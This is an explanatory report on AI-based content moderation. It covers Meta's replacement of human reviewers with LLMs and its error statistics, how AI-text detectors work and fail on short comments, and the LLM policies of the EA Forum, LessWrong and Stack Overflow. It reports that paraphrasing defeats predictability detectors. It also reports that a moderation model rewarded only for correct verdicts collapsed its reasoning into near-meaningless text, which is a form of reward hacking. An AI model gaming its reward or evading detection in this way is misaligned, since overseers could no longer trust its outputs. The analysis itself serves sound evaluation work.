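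Sources disagree about when this happened. The Decoder says that Meta replaced the first half in 2025, while a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), says "this year", meaning 2026. Meta's own documents are consistent only with 2026, since the company was still testing LLMs in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them. Meta therefore went from early deployment to having LLMs handle half of the requests in about three months.

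According to the *Financial Times*'s sources, Meta is mainly trying to save billions of dollars a year to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says it aims to improve quality. Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Zhan and colleagues found that moving between two releases of GPT-4o cut recall by about a fifth, so switching to another developer's model could change many verdicts. The Decoder and heise both report the switch, but neither compares the two models' errors.

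### The claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement in full. The statement gives no sample size, no list of the policies or languages tested and no error rate for the human reviewers.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) partly describes the method. The company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it has consistently done better than the current methods. The experts' decisions are therefore probably the standard for judging both the model and the ordinary reviewers. If so, the 13% means that the model agrees with the experts more often than ordinary reviewers do.

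The improvement is modest if the human reviewers' precision was close to the figure Meta has published. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 items, 900 of them correctly. A model that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes would remove 990 items correctly and 87 wrongly, which raises precision from 90% to 92%. This assumes that "mistakes" means wrong removals, but Meta may also be counting violations that the reviewer or model left up.

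A model can also do better than people on average but worse in some areas. In its March announcement, Meta said that AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes that area, the model's average advantage in the other areas must be smaller than 13%, and in some it may be negative.

### How a model can learn Meta's rules

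Meta has not said exactly how it trains the models it uses for moderation, but according to heise their training data include human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, describes one method in detail and tests it on three moderation tasks built from the company's production data. The researchers used Alibaba's small Qwen models and do not say whether Meta's live systems use the method.

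The model receives instructions, a policy, the content to judge, and details such as the account's name, country and recent posts. It reasons through the policy step by step, then gives a verdict. In ordinary fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce the labelled answer. In reinforcement learning, they have it answer the same case many times, score each answer, and adjust the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely.

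Liu and colleagues score each answer relative to the others on the same case:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model judges a comment eight times, earning a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If two verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct verdict has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the two correct verdicts more likely. If all eight verdicts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

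This probably helps explain one of the paper's most striking results. The researchers had a model answer each of 677 training cases six times and found 61 cases on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for the 566 that the model always got right. (The published groups add up to 703 cases, so at least one of the counts is wrong.)

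When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became nearly meaningless text followed by "true" or "false". The researchers then added rewards for the right format, a suitable length and sound reasoning. They assessed the reasoning using another LLM or human annotations. On one task, the added rewards raised a Qwen model's recall from 0.58 to 0.71 and its precision from 0.43 to 0.54, so nearly half of its flags were still wrong.

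Other training settings mattered more. On the same task, recall at the threshold that gives 90% precision rose from 18% to 85% when the researchers increased the number of examples the model processed before each update from 128 to 2,048.

Such a threshold is hard to set for models that reason before answering. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model gives it, so the model's stated probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Averaging several attempts helped a little, with no consistent gain beyond about four. On another task, the researchers asked the model for a first verdict, then answers to narrower questions such as whether the content contained a link, and then a final verdict. Recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%.

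Reinforcement learning on a few hundred labelled examples often matched ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Meta needs to use fewer labels because, according to the paper, expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce only a few hundred labels a week. Smaller forums may benefit too, since few have the 8,000 past decisions per community that Zhan and colleagues used. They would still need the computing power and somebody who knows how to do the training.

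### One removal in ten, or one item in thousands

Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta reported more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

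All these figures describe the same 52.7 million mistakes. If 36.5 million mistakes were 10% of Facebook's removals, Facebook removed 365 million items. If 16.2 million were 13% of Instagram's, Instagram removed about 125 million. The table assumes 200 billion items of content, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean.

| Denominator | Size | Share that Meta wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Meta removed | About 490 million | 10.8%, or about 1 in 9 |
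| Everything people posted | At least 200 billion | At most 0.026%, or about 1 in 3,800 |

The larger figure measures how reliable removals are. The smaller one is roughly the false-positive rate, the chance that an average acceptable post is removed by mistake, because nearly all posts are acceptable. Even a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean about 200 million mistakes a quarter.

The average risk per post is only 0.026%, but it adds up for people who post often. Somebody who posts three acceptable items a day has about a 25% chance of losing at least one within a year. Across both platforms, the mistakes come to more than 570,000 a day.

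Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company may use two labellers, with a third to settle disagreements. The overall estimate depends mostly on spam, which Meta removes more than anything else. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) puts removals on Facebook at hundreds of millions a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 92% of 350 million spam removals were right, but only half of 10 million removals for violence, overall precision would still be 91%. For this reason, Meta calculates wrong removals separately for each kind of violation, but the headline percentages combine them all, so they are a poor measure of how well Meta judges a heated argument in the comments.

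Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision held steady on Facebook and improved on Instagram while LLMs were taking over half of the review requests, which is decent evidence that the change did not make removals less reliable overall. It does not show that LLMs caused the improvement on Instagram, because Meta was also changing its other systems and deciding which violations to pursue.

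Precision also doesn't count violations that stay up. Social Media Today objected to the 2025 figures because the company was removing less content, which by itself reduces mistakes, and because Meta's automatic detection of bullying and harassment had fallen by 20%. To track what it misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to LLMs. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said the company had also begun to use AI to measure prevalence. A model that misses a kind of violation during moderation might also miss it when measuring prevalence.

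### Employees' warnings

In June, an insider told the *Financial Times* that the LLMs were still removing or hiding harmless content, and that the company lacked the oversight needed for such a fast rollout. According to heise, staff also complained that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

Several employees gave *The Guardian* similar accounts in November, which Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarises. They described "skeleton teams", some of which Meta had cut by half or two-thirds. On several occasions, one employee had gone to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone. They said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that mistakes could happen on a greater scale because software works faster than people.

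As with any automation, a model that misapplies a rule repeats the mistake everywhere until somebody notices, whereas one reviewer who misunderstands the rule makes a few hundred bad decisions. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrong removals for what the company called a very brief period. Based on the previous quarter's rate, that would have meant over half a million extra mistakes a day. A correction also takes effect everywhere at once, but people have to notice the problem first, so cutting the review teams is a risk even if the model is better than the average reviewer.

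Employees' accounts cannot show how common the mistakes are, and people who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs have reason to be critical. But Meta's average doesn't resolve the complaint about other languages. Its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and Meta says they adapt to slang and cultural nuance. Error rates for each language would show whether they do.

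Political takedowns are harder to attribute to AI. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly count rose about sixfold, but the group may also have become better at finding cases. Meta said most of the Brazilian takedowns were to comply with court orders or electoral rules, according to a report in *The Guardian* quoted in *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026). Meta called claims of political bias baseless.

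### Wrongful bans and automated appeals

Losing an account is much worse than losing a comment, but the published precision figures count only content. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from *The New York Times*. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta accused her of fraud in March and marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

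Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

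Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If so, the cases are not evidence against the LLMs, but they still show that appeals failed to correct mistaken bans. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, although Meta had said in March that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A person may decide only after an automated stage that some users never get past, but Meta's description does not mention such a stage.

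The Oversight Board accepts that platforms of this size need automation to find violations, but it objects to removing content by automation alone when the software cannot understand context. In an early case, a classifier removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. After the Board's decision, Meta improved the software's ability to read such text. Over 30 days in 2023, this change sent 2,500 more items to human reviewers instead of removing them. An LLM should handle that post easily, but the remedy depended on having people to review doubtful cases, and Meta is now reducing their number.

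Before the LLM rollout, the Board also warned that automated moderation can quickly add up enough violations to disable an account. It said users should be told whether a person or a machine removed their post and have a chance to explain its context. In March 2026, Meta said the Board would review how the company disables accounts for the first time.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, users have a legal right to some of what the Board recommends. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user specific reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. The requirement does not apply to deceptive bulk advertising.

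An LLM's explanation may not serve the purpose of this rule. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model before reinforcement learning, it wrote well-organised explanations that supported the right verdict but more often contained claims with no basis in the policy. A user who received such an explanation might argue against a reason that had nothing to do with the removal.

Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and platforms may not decide them by automated means alone. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, that would appear to break this rule, which covers her because she runs her business from Portugal. But the meaning of "supervise" is open to argument. A reviewer who approves a model's recommendation every few seconds is technically involved but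 doesn't give the user much of a second opinion. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body under Article 21, though its decision does not bind the platform.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to break these indicators down by official EU language. The breakdown could help to test the employees' complaint about languages other than English, but it need not cover Turkish or Arabic, which are not among the EU's 24 official languages.

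Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from the reporting and complaint rules. They still have a duty to give reasons, so a small commercial forum with European members must explain its removals.

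## AI-text detectors and short comments: how detection works and the Effective Altruism Forum's labels

Some forums use AI-text detectors because a machine-written comment often contains nothing a moderator can quote as evidence, the way they could quote an insult in a harassing comment. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, some look for patterns learned from labelled examples, and some check for a watermark added when the text was generated. All of them work better on an essay than on a two-line reply.

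### How detectors tell machine text from human text

An LLM writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token, so its text tends to consist of likely tokens. A predictability detector runs a finished comment through a language model of its own and records the probability that this model gave to each token that actually came next. It then averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the n tokens of the comment:

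score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it).

The detector labels text that scores above the threshold as machine-written. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this score, called log-likelihood, on passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 3.1% in human passages and 5.0% in machine ones. That gap is about one standard deviation, so the two groups overlap considerably. At 10 tokens, the probabilities were 0.42% and 0.47%, and the gap was a tenth of a standard deviation. Binoculars, a more refined detector, compares how predictable the text is to two related models.

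Developers collect human texts, have an LLM write a counterpart to each on the same subject and at a similar length, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Without the pairing, the classifier might learn that product reviews are human and essays are machine-made. It can pick up any habit that distinguishes the groups, such as favourite words or sentence rhythm, but many such habits only show over several sentences. It may also miss text from an LLM whose output was not in its training data.

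*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) describes a watermarking scheme in which the generator uses a secret key and the preceding token to sort its vocabulary into green and red lists before choosing each token, and then favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can redo the sorting and count the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green and a watermarked model picks green tokens 70% of the time, a 20-token comment would typically contain 14 green tokens, but a person would reach 14 or more by chance about 6% of the time. In a 200-token text, a person would reach 140 or more about once in 100 million attempts. A forum can use this method only if the model's developer adds a watermark and offers a way to check it, and a person who runs an open model at home can leave the watermark out.

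None of these methods work on "M10 x 1, and yes", the best reply in the bicycle forum's thread about a derailleur hanger. An expert and a good model would write nearly the same words, so there is no difference in style to measure and too little choice of words to hide a watermark.

### Error rates at comment length

Short texts cause a second problem, because developers usually choose thresholds on long ones. Scores vary more when they average fewer tokens, so more human comments land above the line by chance. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at which 1% of human texts of 200 tokens count as machine-written. If the average human score stays the same at every length, Janga and Zhan show that the false-positive rate at n tokens is

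1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/200)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The rate is 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

They then tested detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine text from two small open models. The table compares Binoculars with the plain log-likelihood score. The false-positive columns use one threshold for all lengths, chosen to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. The recall columns use a separate threshold for each length, chosen to keep false positives near 5%.

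| Length in tokens | Binoculars: false-positive rate, one threshold | Binoculars: recall, threshold for each length | Log-likelihood: false-positive rate, one threshold | Log-likelihood: recall, threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 36.3% |

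Binoculars roughly follows the formula and wrongly flags far more people as comments get shorter. Log-likelihood errs the other way. A language model has little context for the opening words of any text, so it assigns them all low probability, and short comments are classified as human whoever wrote them. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood catches 3.7% of machine texts while flagging about 5% of human ones, which is no better than chance.

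Choosing a threshold for each length holds the false-positive rate constant, but it doesn't give the detector more information. Suppose that 5% of a forum's 100,000 daily comments are machine-generated and that all the comments are about 50 tokens long. Binoculars would catch 1,080 of the 5,000 machine-generated comments and flag 4,750 human ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector give no verdict at lengths where its recall is too low. When they required 80% recall, their rule gave no verdict at any length up to 200 tokens, and they estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach that recall.

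Trained classifiers can do much better on short texts, though not reliably. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports tests of a classifier on Kazakh text. With a threshold chosen for 50-word texts, the classifier caught 79.4% of machine-written excerpts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of human ones. At those rates, about three in four flags on the same forum would be correct. With the default threshold, however, it flagged 26.9% of human texts of that length. Its catch rate also depended on which model generated the text. After further training on short texts, it caught 98.7% of outputs from the kinds of model it had trained on, but only 45.9% and 61.3% from two models built for Kazakh. The paper recommends printing the error rate for a text's length next to every score, which any forum could demand of a supplier.

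In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting texts to 50 words reduced the recall of Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability detector, from 72% to 32%. The recall of RADAR, a trained classifier, rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts. Binoculars performed about the same at every length tested, which doesn't match Janga and Zhan's results. The two studies used different texts, and published error rates probably won't hold for a forum's own comments.

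Other tests also found that detectors do worse on shorter texts. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector lost accuracy when the researchers shortened student essays from about 300 words to 50. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for human texts correctly identified. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

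Rewording also weakens detectors, especially those based on predictability. When Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model rephrase passages from GPT-2, an early LLM, the AUROC of DetectGPT fell from 0.965 to 0.598, close to chance. A trained classifier from OpenAI still detected about 92% of the passages, down from 100%, at a 1% false-positive rate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found a similar split in 2026, with lighter rewording barely affecting the trained classifiers. Someone who edits a reply drafted by an LLM may also evade a detector unintentionally.

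### A limit that applies to every detector

Better detectors will raise these numbers, but Sadasivan and colleagues proved that there is a limit, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. If all possible texts were sorted into a "human" pile and a "machine" pile in the way that best separates the two kinds of writing, TV would be the share of machine texts in the "machine" pile minus the share of human texts there. It is 0 if people and models write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text.

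No detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV, because flagging texts is just one way of sorting them into piles. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.875. If TV is 0.2, the maximum is 0.68. The proof holds for any detector, including future ones, but it doesn't establish how large TV is, which is what the practical dispute is about.

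The Kazakh classifier's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 78 points on 50-word texts, so TV must have been about 0.78 or more for that material. At 0.78, the theorem allows an AUROC of up to 0.976, so it hardly limited detection there. It matters more for ten-token replies, for models that imitate people better, and for individuals. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the human side of the comparison can be one person's writing, and TV is small for somebody who naturally writes like a chatbot.

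Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic because it covers a single text. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot, where an investigator can collect many posts. Small differences add up, and as long as TV is above zero, enough posts from one source will bring the best possible detector as close to certainty as anyone likes. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to

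(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)),

so halving TV means collecting four times as many. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, makes the related point that the bound takes no account of length.

Checking many comments from one account helps a lot, even at a TV of 0.2. The best possible detector would then have 21% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. If a forum runs it on 20 comments from each account and acts on three or more flags, it catches 82% of accounts that post only machine text and wrongly accuses 0.1% of human ones.

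This result depends on assumptions that forums rarely meet. The basic version assumes that all the texts come from the same source and are independent of one another. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent texts, but detection is harder when a member writes nine of every ten comments and has a model write the tenth. That member's output is only a tenth as far from human writing as a bot's, so by the formula it takes a hundred times as many comments to detect. The result also applies to accounts rather than single comments, so it doesn't help a moderator judge a newcomer's first comment.

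### One member, 200 comments a year

If the bicycle forum checks every comment with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human comments, a member who has never used an LLM and writes 200 comments a year has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of at least one false flag that year. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 18%. A forum that punished people for a single flag would eventually punish most of its regulars. Fears of false accusations were central to Stack Overflow's dispute with its moderators over detectors.

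Chakraborty and colleagues' argument suggests waiting until several of a member's comments have been flagged. Suppose the forum checks each member's comments in batches of 20 and acts only when at least five in a batch are flagged. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, a member who writes without AI would reach five flags in about one batch in 730,000. Over a year of ten batches, the risk is about one in 73,000. However, with the limited detector above, the forum would catch only 41% of accounts that post only machine-written comments per batch.

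The errors are not independent, though, because a person's style carries over between comments. An average false-positive rate of 1% could mean that every member has a 1% risk on every comment, or that 95% of members never trigger the detector while the other 5% trigger it one time in five. For someone in that 5%, the chance of five flags in a batch is 37%, and the chance of at least one such batch in a year is 99%. The rule that looked nearly infallible would then wrongly find almost all of them guilty, on evidence that looks overwhelming.

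Real differences in style do change false-positive rates this much. Janga and Zhan found that one log-likelihood threshold for 50-token texts flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news articles. Such a threshold would wrongly flag a member who writes like an encyclopedia much more often than one who writes like a reporter.

### Non-native English writers

The best-known worry about detectors is that they mislabel the work of people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors were more likely to label English by non-native speakers as machine-written, including essays from the TOEFL, an English test. The usual explanation is that a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar make the text more predictable. But in studies that compare groups of writers, differences in subject or genre can be mistaken for effects of language skill.

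Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by using 135,389 academic texts from an editing company, each in the non-native author's original version and a version edited by a native speaker. They ran 13 detectors at their standard settings. On texts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written because nearly all predate ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the oldest methods, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25.2% and a RoBERTa-based classifier at 93.1%. Rates near 100% mostly show that the standard threshold was useless for this kind of writing.

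Editing the non-native authors' texts cut the false-positive rate of one classifier, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's to 31.6%, which suggests that detectors don't simply penalise non-native English. Depending on the detector, a writer may be at a disadvantage for having imperfect English or for paying to have it edited. Park and colleagues had no comparable texts by native authors, so their results can't show how large the gap between the groups is today. The median original was 950 words long, and the problem could easily be worse in short comments. A forum with many non-native members would have to test its detector on comments they posted before ChatGPT, if it still has them.

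### The Effective Altruism Forum's labels

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Its moderators rejected both banning machine-generated text and leaving the matter to votes. The first version of their policy, from 7 May 2026, asked authors to say at the top of a post if an LLM had written part of it. People who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless notices, while others posted low-effort generated text with a notice claiming it had been substantially edited (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*).

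On 3 July the forum replaced these notices with automatic labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, now scans each post, and the software sorts posts into four bands: no label, partly AI-written, mostly AI-written or almost entirely AI-written. Tremlett and Francis chose bands to avoid relying on exact scores. They haven't published the boundaries, but they set them so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label. This is sensible because an undeserved label seems worse here than a missing one.

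Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This keeps honest writers from first seeing the label in public, but it also lets others revise until the label goes away. An author who disagrees can email the moderators, or report their own post and explain. A person then has to decide. Rereading the post won't help much because the detector has already analyzed its wording, so earlier drafts would be better evidence. Craig Green, who commented on the policy, wondered about publishing authors' conversations with their LLMs, which would also help readers judge.

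The moderators had been checking posts with Pangram during the disclosure period and call it "remarkably accurate". They give no figures, and they would have had trouble noticing its misses, since a machine-written post that neither the detector nor the moderators caught would have looked like an ordinary post. Their confidence is still some evidence that detection of full-length posts has kept up with the models. In the comments on LessWrong's 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, someone who could still usually spot AI-generated submissions expected to lose that ability within months.

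The forum does not label comments or quick takes (short, informal posts), and only asks people to disclose when they have used AI to write them. This fits the evidence on length, though the moderators may have had other reasons. They do threaten a ban in one case, when somebody feeds popular posts to an LLM and publishes its replies to build a reputation, but they treat that as spam. To prove it, they would need to look at the account's behaviour as well as its wording.

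A label is milder than removal, but it has consequences. The moderators move low-quality posts off the front page, and they consider fully AI-written text overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a forum member, objected to the first version because a notice at the top suggested that something was wrong with the post. Tremlett agreed that it was partly meant to slightly discourage AI drafting.

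Members also disagreed about whether the rule should police wording. Brad West argued that someone can repeat an LLM's faulty research in their own words and escape the rule, while someone who worked through an argument with an LLM over many drafts gets caught. Nick Laing answered that votes can sort good arguments from bad ones, but he also wants to know whose words he is reading, which votes can't show. If only the quality of ideas matters, West is right and the labels add little that votes don't. If readers come partly to meet other people, as Laing does, a well-argued post by a machine is still a kind of deception, and a label is an easy remedy.

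### LessWrong's stricter rule

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, took Laing's side of that argument further when it updated its LLM policy in March 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, its moderators want a post to work as testimony, so that an author asked "why are you so confident of this?" never has to answer that an LLM wrote the sentence. Authors must put LLM output in a marked block that names the model, including text that an LLM wrote and a person edited, and human text that an LLM substantially edited. Lightly edited text, code, and human writing based on an LLM's research need no block.

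LessWrong automatically rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold on the site's detector. In March the moderators extended this rule from new members to established ones and announced that they would lower the threshold. Unlike the Effective Altruism Forum, which tolerates missed AI text to avoid wrong labels, LessWrong accepts more wrong rejections to keep AI text out, even though a wrong rejection harms an author more than a wrong label does.

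Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, asked whether the rule covered him. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini write it up in his style, and edits the result. The written definition seemed to include this, but moderators told him that the four posts he listed were fine, partly because they had scored 0.0 on the detector. They set the limit at an LLM rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs. A detector has only the finished text and cannot check this directly, so in practice an author breaks the rule when the result sounds like an LLM.

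Nanda proposed that authors vouch for their text as if they had written every word. The moderators refused because they had found even respected members surprisingly bad at judging whether they stood behind their text. One member's experience supports the moderators. He had protested that he was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts that an LLM had tidied from his dictation, and had noticed no change in his meaning. He later called the texts "basically useless" and said he was rewriting them by hand, though he mostly blamed his dictation for leaving out too much.

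The later copy of *New LessWrong Editor!* adds advice that people who are not fluent in English should write in their own language and ask an LLM for a word-for-word translation, with no embellishment. The moderators say that this usually reads well and doesn't trigger their detector. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter, David T, said he would rather read such a writer's own thoughts with a few grammar errors than an LLM's smoother version with other ideas mixed in. The LessWrong method is meant to convey the writer's own thoughts in fluent English, but it depends on the LLM doing only what it was asked, which a writer who needs a translation may not be able to check.

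## Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers and the moderators' strike of 2023

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had a bitter dispute about false accusations three years before the Effective Altruism Forum began labelling posts. It is the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. A company owns the network, but volunteers do most of the moderation. Users elect a few moderators who can delete answers and suspend accounts. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their answers, so some had a reason to post many answers quickly.

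OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the moderators who were on Stack Overflow that weekend banned its answers on 5 December. They called the ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), people had posted thousands of answers that looked good, were often wrong and took almost no effort to produce. Only somebody who knew the subject and read closely could spot the errors. The company later estimated that people posted about 700 generated answers a week in early 2023. If checking one takes ten minutes, checking them all would take about 117 hours of expert work a week.

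The moderators therefore acted against the people posting instead of judging each answer. They could suspend anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the answers were otherwise acceptable. The company supported them at first, letting each site set its own rule and allowing Stack Overflow's moderators to suspend people for 30 days on a first offence.

### The signs moderators looked for

Some people pasted in answers that still included a chatbot's remark about its knowledge cutoff, which showed that the answers were generated. Otherwise, moderators looked for wording and structure typical of ChatGPT, long answers posted faster than anyone could type them, and sudden changes in style. In a comment kept in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), one user described relying heavily on a poster's history once an answer seemed suspicious.

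A Stack Overflow moderator wrote during the strike that detectors of generated text had been plainly unreliable since about the second week, and that few if any of the team used them. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the strike, likewise found moderators saying that they had relied mainly on their own rules of thumb.

### The instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop using AI detectors and, generally, to stop suspending people for AI-generated content. Stack Exchange (2023) published the text two months later. The company accepted only an author's admission about the particular contribution as evidence, and moderators were not to ask for one. Chatbot phrases left in a post counted as an admission. Moderators had to ignore or decline reports based on detectors or intuition. They could still suspend somebody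 for posting a flood of poor answers, as long as they based the suspension on quality and not on AI use.

This standard would have prevented nearly all wrongful suspensions for AI use, but it would have caught only people who admitted using a chatbot or left its stock phrases in their posts.

The next day, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company published a milder version that asked for a "very strict standard of evidence" before a suspension. Moderators were not allowed to share the private text, so they could not show users how much further it went. One wrote that staff had forbidden even deleting answers because they were generated.

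### The company's evidence against detectors

The company had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, so every flag was a mistake. The detectors flagged 32% of those posts, give or take 6 points. Counting a post as generated if either of two detectors flagged it raised the rate to around 50%, and requiring both lowered it to around 12%.

The company also wrote that 50% of the posts flagged by either detector could be human work, which confuses the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The company estimated that about 2.5% of answers were generated in early 2023. At that rate, about 95% of the posts flagged by either detector would be human work even if the pair caught every generated answer, as would 82% of the posts flagged by both. The case against relying on detectors alone was therefore stronger than the company made it.

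In June, Stack Exchange published a second test, which ran one detector on 500 older answers of at least 400 characters. The detector wrongly flagged 18% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and about 8% at 0.9. The company wanted a rate below 2%, which the detector reached only at 0.9975, and that estimate was based on about ten answers.

The company then applied the same one-in-50 limit to suspensions, meaning that at most one suspended person in 50 could be innocent. This was much stricter than a 2% false-positive rate, but it would still have allowed about 150 wrongful suspensions in six months.

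If moderators rarely used detectors, none of this measures their mistakes. The company argued that people had learned what ChatGPT "sounds" like partly from detector scores. That may be true of how some users judge wording, but people can notice without a detector that someone has posted three long answers in five minutes.

### The estimate of wrongful suspensions

The company judged the moderators by comparing suspensions with its own estimate of how much generated text people were posting. Before the ban, among users who posted three or more answers in a given week, moderators suspended about 0.4% within the next three weeks. Once moderators could suspend people for a first use of ChatGPT, the share rose to 6.6% and stayed there.

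The company used saved drafts to estimate how many answers were generated. Its software saves a draft when a user stops typing for a few seconds, so someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts. By this measure, generated answers had fallen from about 700 a week to between 70 and 100. If every suspended user had posted three generated answers in the week, the total would have been at least 330. On these figures, no more than about 30% of the suspensions of frequent answerers could have been correct.

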